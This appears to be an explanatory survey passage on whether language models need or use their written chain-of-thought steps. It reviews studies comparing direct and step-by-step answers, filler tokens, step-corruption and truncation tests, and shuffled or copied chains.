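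Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many questions. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. It also helps to count how many answers changed, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

### The pattern in 2024

For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that reported scores both with and without written steps, giving 1,218 comparisons in total. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

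Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, gave similar results. On the exam questions of MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. The equals sign is a convenient marker for calculation, but a slightly circular one, since a response that contains an equation is already doing calculation.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, which means turning a problem into equations or formal statements, from execution, which means solving them. Written steps helped mainly with execution, and an external solver did even better at it. They found no overall gain from written steps on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, although writing out the intermediate fact might be expected to help.

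These results come from models that were prompted to write steps. They predate most models trained to reason at length, so they are a poor guide to how much those models gain from writing steps.

### Twenty-five tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas's comparison, from November 2026, covers maths word problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge (StrategyQA) and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 46% to 69%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 52% to 77%. The chains averaged about 200 tokens for Llama and 245 for Qwen. The averages conceal very different tasks:

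| Task | Llama, direct | Llama, steps | Qwen, direct | Qwen, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Counting objects in a description | 41% | 80% | 49% | 79% |
| Tracking five objects as people swap them | 16% | 58% | 19% | 84% |
| Ordering five objects from clues | 37% | 51% | 54% | 65% |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 30% | 42% | 50% | 52% |
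| Judging what caused an event | 53% | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Recommending a film | 63% | 53% | 66% | 60% |

Both models clearly needed written steps to solve maths word problems. They also needed them to track swapped objects, where their scores without written steps were no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

Written steps made little difference to accuracy on causal judgement. Llama's accuracy rose six points and Qwen's fell one, but with only 187 questions, neither change is clearly different from zero. Both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, with or without them, so the result doesn't show that they could judge causes without writing out their reasoning.

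The ordering tasks closely resemble the puzzle about the five talks. Qwen got half of the seven-object puzzles right directly, when guessing would give about 14%, and writing an average of 426 tokens added only two points. A reader who assumed that a puzzle with so many clues must need written steps would be wrong about this model, or at least about the half it could already solve. (The questions were public well before either model's release, so recall may account for some of the direct answers.)

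Models of nearly the same size also differ in how much they need written steps. On a task about the correct order of adjectives, writing out steps raised Llama's score by 4 points and Qwen's by 22.

### Inability or poor elicitation?

A model may fail to answer directly because it can't do the work without writing, or because the prompt didn't draw out an ability it has. To find out what was missing from the direct runs, Mehrafarin and Konstas used activation patching. They saved the model's internal state at every token of each written chain, from a late layer (layer 29 of 32 in Llama). Then they replaced the state at the end of the direct prompt with one of the saved states and let the model continue from there.

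On average, 17% of Llama's saved states and 28% of Qwen's led the direct run to the correct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas call these states "recovering" and the others "failed". For each question, they averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and rotated the direct prompt's last state to point in that direction. Accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, well above their accuracy with full chains, and replies averaged only 19 tokens. With this method, Llama also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both with and without written steps, and Qwen 70%.

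These results don't show that the models could have answered directly all along, because the method uses the answer key to decide which states count as recovering. With nearly 200 saved states per question and only two possible answers, some state will probably lead to the right one by luck. A direction built from such states could do little more than push the model to answer "True".

A model is unlikely to get arithmetic right by chance, but on these problems the models went back to writing out steps. With the new direction, Llama used 39 tokens on a typical maths word problem and 55 on a multistep calculation, setting out short sums without the surrounding prose. This is good evidence that the full chains were longer than necessary, but Llama was still working in writing rather than answering directly.

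Mehrafarin and Konstas also did not find a way to reach these states without first running the chain and grading the results. Using a direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, which was little or no improvement for either. A program designed to predict the direction from the direct prompt didn't help either. Their results show that an internal state leading to the right answer usually exists, but not that the model can reach it from the question.

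Gains from prompt changes that don't use the answer key are better evidence of poor elicitation. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died, it got 64.7% right without written steps. Repeating the question five times in the prompt raised this to 84.7%, so a good part of the model's original errors on this task came from the prompt.

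Sometimes a score stays low after such changes. *Physics of Language Models* also tried other wordings, answer formats and kinds of two-hop question in its birth-year test, and the models still could not answer reliably. This makes it more likely that the models lack the ability, but failed prompts can't prove it, however many are tried, so a direct score is best read as a lower limit on what a model can do without writing.

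### Joining facts from training

Yao and colleagues' experiments with small models suggested that questions linking several recalled facts are especially hard to answer directly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. For example, a model might learn from one document that Russ is married to Hay and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then have to say where Russ's spouse was born.

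The models recalled the individual facts and generally answered well when they wrote out the steps. When asked for the city directly, they did no better than chance, even though their training data included direct answers for 450 other couples.

One possible reason was that the model had stored the facts in the wrong order, with the marriage in a later layer than the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the upper ones, but the direct answers did not improve. When the model learns about Russ, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but to find the birthplace it needs "Hay" as an input. They suspect that the internal form that suits one purpose does not suit the other. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads it like any other word.

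The models could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator or release year of that person's favourite language. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of such two-hop questions correctly, compared with about 65% of questions about the second fact alone. Training could not have given it a shortcut from a fictional person to those answers, so it must have combined the facts internally, though unreliably.

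Success also depends on the kind of item that links the two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models it covers joined the two facts 80% of the time when the linking item was a country, but 5% when it was a year.

Stronger models are better at answering multi-hop questions without written steps. One test uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, with facts chosen so that guessing the most common answer works less than 5% of the time. Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 about 10% and 4%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. There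 is a small chance that Gemini sometimes wrote out reasoning that the interface did not return, which would make its scores too high.

Those scores for Gemini and Opus 4 come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. As in Balesni and colleagues' experiments, having the facts in the prompt made the task far easier. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones.

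### Models of late 2026

Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on 24 prompts. One group of questions starts from a city, takes the inventor after whom its airport is named, counts the letters in the surname and asks for the element with that atomic number. Subramani made it harder by describing the city in more and more roundabout ways:

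| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so small differences mean little. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The interface showed zero reasoning tokens every time. He had made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

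Subramani's tentative explanation is that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before producing a token. A loop can carry the whole internal vector back to the early layers without any writing, giving the model another chance to look up a fact stored there. He did not test this, and OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater intelligence.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures direct answering on a wider range of tasks. It defines a model's time horizon as how long a typical person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Across 14 models and 43 benchmarks, the horizon without written steps doubled about every 373 days, reaching roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5. The doubling time is very uncertain (95% interval of 167 to 691 days), and some benchmarks test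 recall more than reasoning.

Early estimates for Astra were around 30 minutes, far above that trend. The figure is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which makes it hard to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate also doesn't mean that Astra can do everything a person can do in half an hour without written reasoning. Subramani thinks someone who knew the facts could answer the airport questions in under two minutes, yet Astra usually failed the hardest of them.

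We therefore cannot assume that a strong model needs to write out its reasoning to answer a question with three or four hops. We have to run the comparison on the model we are studying and repeat it for each new version.

### Filler tokens

The numbers from 1 to 300 that helped Gemini are filler tokens, which are text unrelated to the question, placed between the question and the answer. A row of dots works too. Filler is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it cannot pass on a written result. But the model runs through its layers again for each extra token, which lets an ordinary transformer do more computation in parallel. Filler still doesn't let the model feed a result back into its lower layers, as writing the result down does.

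According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), the early models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly, although researchers could train small transformers to benefit from it. Later models often benefit without special training, but not all do. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score when answering directly on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers 13 models and finds no statistically significant gain for GLM-5 on either arithmetic or four-digit multiplication.

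Brauer and colleagues found some of the largest improvements from filler in the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On systems of equations where each value depends on an earlier one, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because a token can't attend to later text.

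They then examined the model's states at the filler positions with a logit lens, which converts an internal vector into the words it makes most likely. When DeepSeek had to add two recalled numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so DeepSeek had recalled the facts but failed to add them. The dots alone would not have revealed this.

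To recover such values without knowing them in advance, Brauer and colleagues collected the 50 words that stood out most across the filler positions and asked other language models to pick out the intermediate values. The best judge was right 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the task and model. The tasks had one or two obvious intermediate values, and less tidy reasoning may be much harder to read.

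The filler states also affected the answer. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to recall and copied the filler states from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's candidates, and the model output it 13% of the time.

A third condition, with filler of about the same length in place of the steps, can help show why a written chain improves a model's answers. The model might build on the steps, or it might benefit partly from the extra computation a long chain allows. If filler improves the answers as much as the steps do, the model does not need the steps' content, but if the steps help much more, their content probably matters.

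### The same-answer measure

The comparison can also serve as a measure of faithfulness, though not a good one. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain:

same-answer rate = questions answered identically both ways / all questions

They reasoned that if the chain leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have reached that answer beforehand and written the steps to justify it. The rate of unchanged answers also agreed well with tests in which they cut chains short or inserted mistakes. Because it took less work to measure, they used it instead of those tests to compare models of different sizes.

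Among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, how often a model gave the same answer with and without written steps fell as size increased to 13 billion, then rose. Above 13 billion, larger models therefore looked less faithful.

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the test on open models. Their smallest Pythia models also had high same-answer rates, but they were bad at the tasks and tended to pick the same option letter whatever the question. A model that always picks A will give the same answer with and without a chain, so its same-answer rate is not evidence about its reasoning. To correct for this bias, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked for a second direct answer, and divided the same-answer rate by the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter again.

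After the correction, the V for the Pythia models became much flatter, so letter bias explains much of the left-hand side of the V, where small models look unfaithful. It does not explain the right-hand side, because larger models in the Llama 2 family still looked less faithful after the correction.

The better explanation for why the large models' answers with and without steps match so often is that these models are more often right. If a model gets 90% of questions right directly and 95% with steps, it must give the same correct answer both ways on at least 85% of them, however it uses the steps. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B gets 9% of maths word problems right directly and 85% with steps, so its answers can match on at most 24% of them (9% where both are right and 15% where both are wrong).

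The correction strengthens this link. A model that always picks A gets a corrected score of 1, since both rates are 100%. A model that knows the answers to four-option questions will choose the same letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time, so a same-answer rate of 90% is divided by about 25%, giving a score of 3.6. Across the models and benchmarks that Bentham and colleagues tested, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected measure, compared with 2.5% in the uncorrected rate. They advise against using the corrected measure to assess faithfulness, and the uncorrected rate is no more reliable. Both mostly reflect whether a model needs its steps, which the two accuracy scores show more directly.

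### Steps a model does not need but still uses

The comparison involves two separate runs, and a model may work differently in each. On film recommendation in the 25-task study, for example, Llama scored 63% when it answered directly and 53% when it wrote steps, so on at least a tenth of the questions it went from a right answer to a wrong one. It did not need steps to answer those questions, but writing them seems to have changed its answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that the steps may have confused the model.

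The same can happen when both answers are right. Suppose a model always answers the question about Ben's meeting with "11:00", with or without a chain. In the direct run, it must have found the room silently. In the other run, it may have written "Ben is in room 4" and then looked up the meeting for the room it had written. If it had written "room 7" by mistake, it might have answered "14:00". Changing the written step in that particular run would test this.

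## Cutting short or corrupting the written steps

Lanham and colleagues developed the standard tests of whether an answer depends on the written steps. They had a model with 175 billion parameters write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, then edited the chains in four ways:

- In *early answering*, they cut the chain after the first sentence, the second sentence and so on, and asked for an answer each time.
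- In *adding mistakes*, they replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model write the rest of the chain from there.
- In *paraphrasing*, a language model that could not see the question reworded the start of the chain, and the original model continued it.
- In the *filler* test, they replaced the whole chain with dots.

Cutting the chain short or adding mistakes to it tests whether the answer depends on the chain's content. The other two edits test whether the chain helps in another way. Replacing it with dots tests whether the model benefits from the extra computation, and paraphrasing it tests whether its choice of words carries hidden information. Dots did not raise this model's accuracy, though they help some later models, and paraphrasing barely lowered accuracy, so neither explanation seemed right for this model.

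One question was about a people of whom 30% own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model's chain multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, the correct answer. After an edit changed the 24% in the chain to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the edited figure even though the figure in the question was still 24%.

To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original chain remained, and measured the area above the curve. This is roughly the average share of answers that an edit changes, so it is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it always does. These are the results for four of the eight sets:

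| Questions | Cuts | Mistakes | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet editing it changed more answers than on any other set except algebra. The model used its chain on these questions even though it did not need it. On all eight sets, inserting a mistake into the chain changed more answers than cutting it short. A cut only removes information, while a mistake also gives the model a wrong result to build on.

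If the answer changes when the written steps are cut short or corrupted, the model was probably using them. If it stays the same, the model may already have had the answer, needed only the earlier steps, or corrected the errors. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so they used each test to check for one kind of failure and treated none as conclusive.

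### Continuing from a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of the mistake test and classified how models respond. They took a model's correct answers that had at least three steps and altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Then they deleted everything after that step and had the model continue.

In one of their examples, the original step is that a girl buys 3 more apples, so she has 5 + 3 = 8. The altered step has her buy 7, for a total of 12. The model can respond in three ways:

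- *Silent bypass*: it writes that she has 8 apples, without mentioning the 7.
- *Self-correction*: it writes something like "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7".
- *Error propagation*: it continues with 12 apples and gets the wrong answer.

The main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. From 7,691 correctly answered questions, Jia and Mu obtained 21,238 continuations:

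| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder a set was for Gemma, the more often a wrong step led it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps have little effect on the answer when tasks are easy for the model, but that the answer comes to depend on them as tasks become harder.

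#### The task or the type of error

The comparison between sets is not quite fair, because Jia and Mu used different kinds of errors. In GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. In the other two sets, they inserted false statements, such as a reversed conclusion or a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

They therefore ran the missing combinations. False statements in GSM8K chains led to wrong answers in 6.5% of 5,400 continuations, close to the 3.9% for wrong numbers. Wrong numbers in multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard led to wrong answers in 64.5% of 939 continuations, about 16 times the rate for wrong numbers in GSM8K. The size of the error made little difference, since adding one to a number did about as much damage as doubling it.

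Jia and Mu also fitted a regression in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for only 0.8%. This probably understates the effect of the type of error. On the same multistep arithmetic, wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, but false statements did so in only 18.6%. A wrong number goes straight into the next calculation, whereas a model can often ignore a false remark beside it. The regression also treats multistep arithmetic as its own difficulty level, which includes only wrong numbers, so it cannot distinguish the effect of difficulty from that of error type at that level.

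Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because all the questions have four options and received the same kinds of error. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma was 93% accurate, to 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate, and 53.7% in the global facts category.

Even here, lucky guesses may account for part of the trend. Gemma got 38% of the abstract algebra questions right. With four options, the correction for guessing implies that knowledge accounts for about 17 points of that score and lucky guesses for the other 21. More than half of the right answers that Jia and Mu kept for this subject would then be guesses, and any change to the preceding text can easily change a guess. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer did reuse more of the words introduced by the edit, which suggests that the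 model was following the edit. On MMLU, however, the difference was small. Those continuations reused 3.8% of the words, compared with 1.9% after a silent bypass.

#### How reliable the labels are

A program can check whether the final answer is wrong, but telling a silent bypass from a self-correction takes judgement. Jia and Mu first used simple keyword rules and gave the cases these could not settle to Claude Haiku. They then had Haiku relabel all 15,336 continuations in which the error did not propagate, using four versions of its instructions. The share it labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. This share depends heavily on how one classifies a model that calculates with the right number but never mentions the wrong one. We therefore cannot tell from these labels how often models notice an error and how often they ignore it.

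The rate of error propagation was identical under all four versions only because the judge did not reconsider those cases. In a more informative check, two people independently labelled 500 continuations. They always agreed with each other on whether an error had led to a wrong answer. Their labels matched the original ones in 96.2% of cases on that question, but in only 76.0% when they also had to distinguish silent bypass from self-correction. Most of the mismatches were continuations originally labelled as self-corrections that both people labelled as silent bypasses.

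The check also showed that the scoring program had marked some right answers in BIG-Bench Hard as wrong, usually because it picked up a stray letter "A" from the text. In a small random sample, the two people found error propagation in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found it in 15% of MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The three sets stay in the same order, but the 40.9% in the table is probably too high. The multistep arithmetic result is less likely to be affected, because its answers are whole numbers and the program compares them directly.

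#### Two other models

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern with higher rates of error propagation (12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard). It was also less accurate than Gemma on all three.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, followed errors much less often: 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its work. But the model writes a long thinking section before setting out its solution in numbered steps, and the edits changed only the numbered steps. If the thinking section was still in the context, the model could instead have taken the right values from there.

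This model's error rates follow its own accuracy, which was higher on MMLU (52.4%) than on GSM8K (38.5%) and lowest on BIG-Bench Hard (20.2%). Jia and Mu instead treat its low rate on MMLU as an exception to the difficulty trend.

### The same questions in different languages

Psychology and college mathematics differ in more than difficulty. *The Reliance Hypothesis* avoids this problem by using the same questions in every language, from English to Yoruba, which has far less training text.

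One of its tests replaces a single word in the chain with its opposite and checks whether the model becomes less confident in its original answer. On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, confidence fell for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. When it fell, the average drop was not significantly larger in languages with less text. So more of a model's answers seem to depend on the chain in Yoruba than in English, but those answers don't seem to depend on it more strongly.

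Comparing individual questions supports the explanation that recall accounts for the difference between the languages. Among knowledge questions with usable output in both languages, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For questions that depend mainly on reasoning, which a model cannot answer by recall in any language, the counts were 73 for Yoruba only and 40 for English only.

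The models produced a usable chain and answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% in English, so the Yoruba results come from an unusual selection of answers. The model that made the edits was unreliable and often changed more than one word. When the analysis includes only true one-word edits, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions is smaller and no longer statistically significant. The trend also does not appear when the chain is cut to its first third. The result is most robust when the whole chain is replaced with dots, which needs no editing model.

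The paper suggests that overseeing a model by reading its chain of thought may be most informative in languages with little training text. This follows only if the chain also mentions whatever influenced the answer, which these tests do not measure.

### A bypassed step is not a bypassed chain

On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B silently bypassed the wrong step in 79.7% of cases. Jia and Mu attribute such results to arithmetic shortcuts inside the model, which let it reach the answer without using the altered chain. If so, Llama should answer most of these questions correctly without written steps. Yet in Mehrafarin and Konstas's comparison, it got only 9% of GSM8K questions right when answering directly.

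Jia and Mu kept only the questions that Llama had first answered correctly, which were 55.3% of the total. This selection could raise the share of questions Llama can answer directly, but only to about 16% at most, assuming the 9% applies to Jia and Mu's questions too. Silent shortcuts to the final answer therefore cannot explain a bypass rate of almost 80%.

More likely, Llama redoes the step in writing. The edit changes one number in the chain, but the girl still buys 3 apples in the prompt's problem. The model can look up the 3 again, write the correct sum and carry on. This bypasses the altered step, but the model still needs written steps to reach the answer.

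Jia and Mu prefer forced continuation to asking for the answer in a new turn, because a new turn lets the model work out the problem from scratch. But a model can also do this in a continuation if it can keep writing.

We can check this explanation by taking away the chance to write more. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered a step (for example, making 15 × 2 equal 32), deleted all the later steps and looked at the model's answer immediately. They measured the answer's margin *M*, which is the score of the first token of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong token. The percentage of the margin lost is

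100 × (*M* with the full chain − *M* with the altered chain) / |*M* with the full chain|

On GSM8K, the right answer's margin over the best wrong one fell by 96.7% on average for Llama 3.1 8B (95% interval 69% to 122%). It fell by 61.5% for Gemma-2-9B, although that model had bypassed 94.5% of errors on the same set when it could continue writing.

Ye and colleagues both altered a step and removed the steps after it, so we cannot tell how much of the loss came from the error. Cutting the chain at the same place but leaving the step correct would show this. The distinction matters less for Llama's bypasses, because the model could not make up for the loss without writing, whichever change caused it.

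In other tasks, models can answer without the rest of the chain. Gemma-2-9B was 99% accurate on a set of logic problems about invented categories, and its margin for the right answer grew by about half when Ye and colleagues altered the chain and cut it short.

The question about Ben's meeting shows why the test is worth running both ways. Suppose the model writes that Ben is in room 4, and we change the 4 to a 7.

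| What the model does next | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 14:00 | It used the room in the chain |
| Answers at once | 11:00 | It found Ben's room in the list without writing |
| Continues writing | 14:00 | It used the room in the chain |
| Continues writing, mentions room 4 | 11:00 | It looked up Ben's room again, and may still need to write it down |

An investigator who only lets the model continue and records only the final answer will see 11:00 and may wrongly conclude that the chain had no effect on the answer.

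### Where in the chain the answer settles

Cutting a chain after every sentence can also show when the model arrives at its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) calls an answer available at a given cut if the model gives it when asked there, and stable if it stays correct at every later cut. A model may guess correctly after the third sentence and then answer wrongly after the fourth, so one correct early answer does not prove that the rest of the chain was unnecessary.

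In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through chains of thought written by three reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The questions were competition maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. After each sentence *i*, they closed the thinking section, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it, *p*ᵢ. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁, the *commitment boundary*.

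The rise was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Some chains went straight from no clear answer to the final one. In others, the model first became confident in a different answer and later dropped it. On competition maths, these chains were more than twice as long.

Gemma 4 typically reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Afterwards, the models often wrote sentences that seemed to question or recheck the answer, but the answer didn't change.

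Scalena and colleagues excluded any question the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so they studied only chains that clearly helped. Written steps can therefore be necessary for an answer even when most of the chain comes after the answer has settled.

#### Changing numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text still had an effect by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought by up to five in either direction. The questions came from AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition.

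| Numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The experiment that changed earlier numbers also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no correct later text to use. The experiment that changed later numbers kept all the correct earlier text.

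Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues call this part of the chain epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little to no effect on the answer. That is true of deleting the text, but errors in it can still change the answer if it is left in the prompt.

#### Stopping early

A model could save time by ending its chain of thought once its answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect that point from the model's internal states and stopped the chain there. The typical reduction in chain length ranged from 6% to 55%, depending on the model and task.

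Cutting more text generally lowered accuracy more. On competition maths, stopping at the first sign of the boundary cut 39% of the text and kept 89% of the accuracy of full chains. Waiting for five such signs in a row cut 26% and kept 98%. But on logic puzzles, cutting only 6% lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

These savings also depend on the added phrase, which pushes the model to answer when it might otherwise have kept considering alternatives. The boundary therefore marks where the model would give its final answer if made to stop, not necessarily where it would have stopped looking for errors.

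Ye and colleagues found that the important steps come later, with the most damaging one usually 70% to 85% of the way through. Their chains had at most 16 steps and came from ordinary chat models, which recheck their work less at the end than reasoning models do. On the 16-step logic problems, however, the most damaging step for two of the three models was the last one.

### Shuffling the sentences

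If a model follows a chain from one step to the next, putting the sentences in random order ought to confuse it. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that it hardly does. They had one model write a chain, scrambled it, and gave it to the same model or another one to answer the question. The models were from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. For one pairing, the results on 1,500 questions were:

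| Text given with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9% |
| Full chain | 84.2% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% |

Shuffled sentences kept 98% of the chain's benefit. Even a random jumble of its words kept 57%.

Wang and Wei removed sentences that state the answer, such as "the answer is C", and accuracy hardly changed, so copying such a sentence does not explain the result. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, accuracy fell, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so general background information does not explain the result either.

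Wang and Wei conclude that most of the benefit of a finished chain comes from its words and the short phrases they form. The order of reasoning still matters when the model writes the chain, because it has to work out the first result before it can use it in the second step. Shuffling the sentences happens after that work is complete, so the results are still on the page.

In the meeting question, for example, "The meeting in room 4 is at 11:00. Ben is in room 4" contains everything a model needs, whichever sentence comes first. But a model that writes its steps has to find Ben's room before it can look up the right meeting.

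### Copying the last number

Small models may use even less of a finished chain. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. Liu edited chains that had led to correct answers, added a final-answer marker and recorded the number the model gave next, without letting it write any further steps.

| Chain given to the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
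|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Answer left in place, other numbers wrong | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Other numbers right, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut off before the answer appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No chain | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

(The figures are percentages of correct answers, from slightly different selections of problems. Gemma's are low throughout because it copes badly with this way of inserting text.)

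Wrong numbers in all the other steps made almost no difference as long as the chain ended with the right answer. When a wrong number replaced that answer, accuracy collapsed, even though every earlier step was correct. The models mostly copied the last number. This is a lookup, like finding Ben's room in the staff list, except that the model finds the number in its own chain.

A wrong last number also hurt Qwen's accuracy more than a missing one. When Liu cut the chain off before the answer, Qwen could finish the calculation in 40% of cases, usually because only one operation remained. When there was a wrong number to copy, it almost never did the calculation.

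The wording around the number also affects how often models copy it. When Liu appended a wrong number in the form "the answer is X", Qwen and Llama copied it almost 90% of the time. In the form "Note: X", Qwen copied it 21% of the time and Llama 34%. So the models were picking out text that resembled an answer, not simply the most recent number.

The position of the answer helps explain why small models also tolerate shuffled sentences on arithmetic. When Liu kept the sentence with the answer at the end and shuffled the rest, Qwen and Llama regained 99% and 93% of the accuracy they had lost through full shuffling. The models were much more sensitive to order on two tasks without a number to copy.

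Larger models were harder to mislead in this way. Qwen2.5-7B copied a wrong last number only 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the number. Liu tested only two models of this size, but the results are a reason not to assume that larger models copy as readily as small ones.

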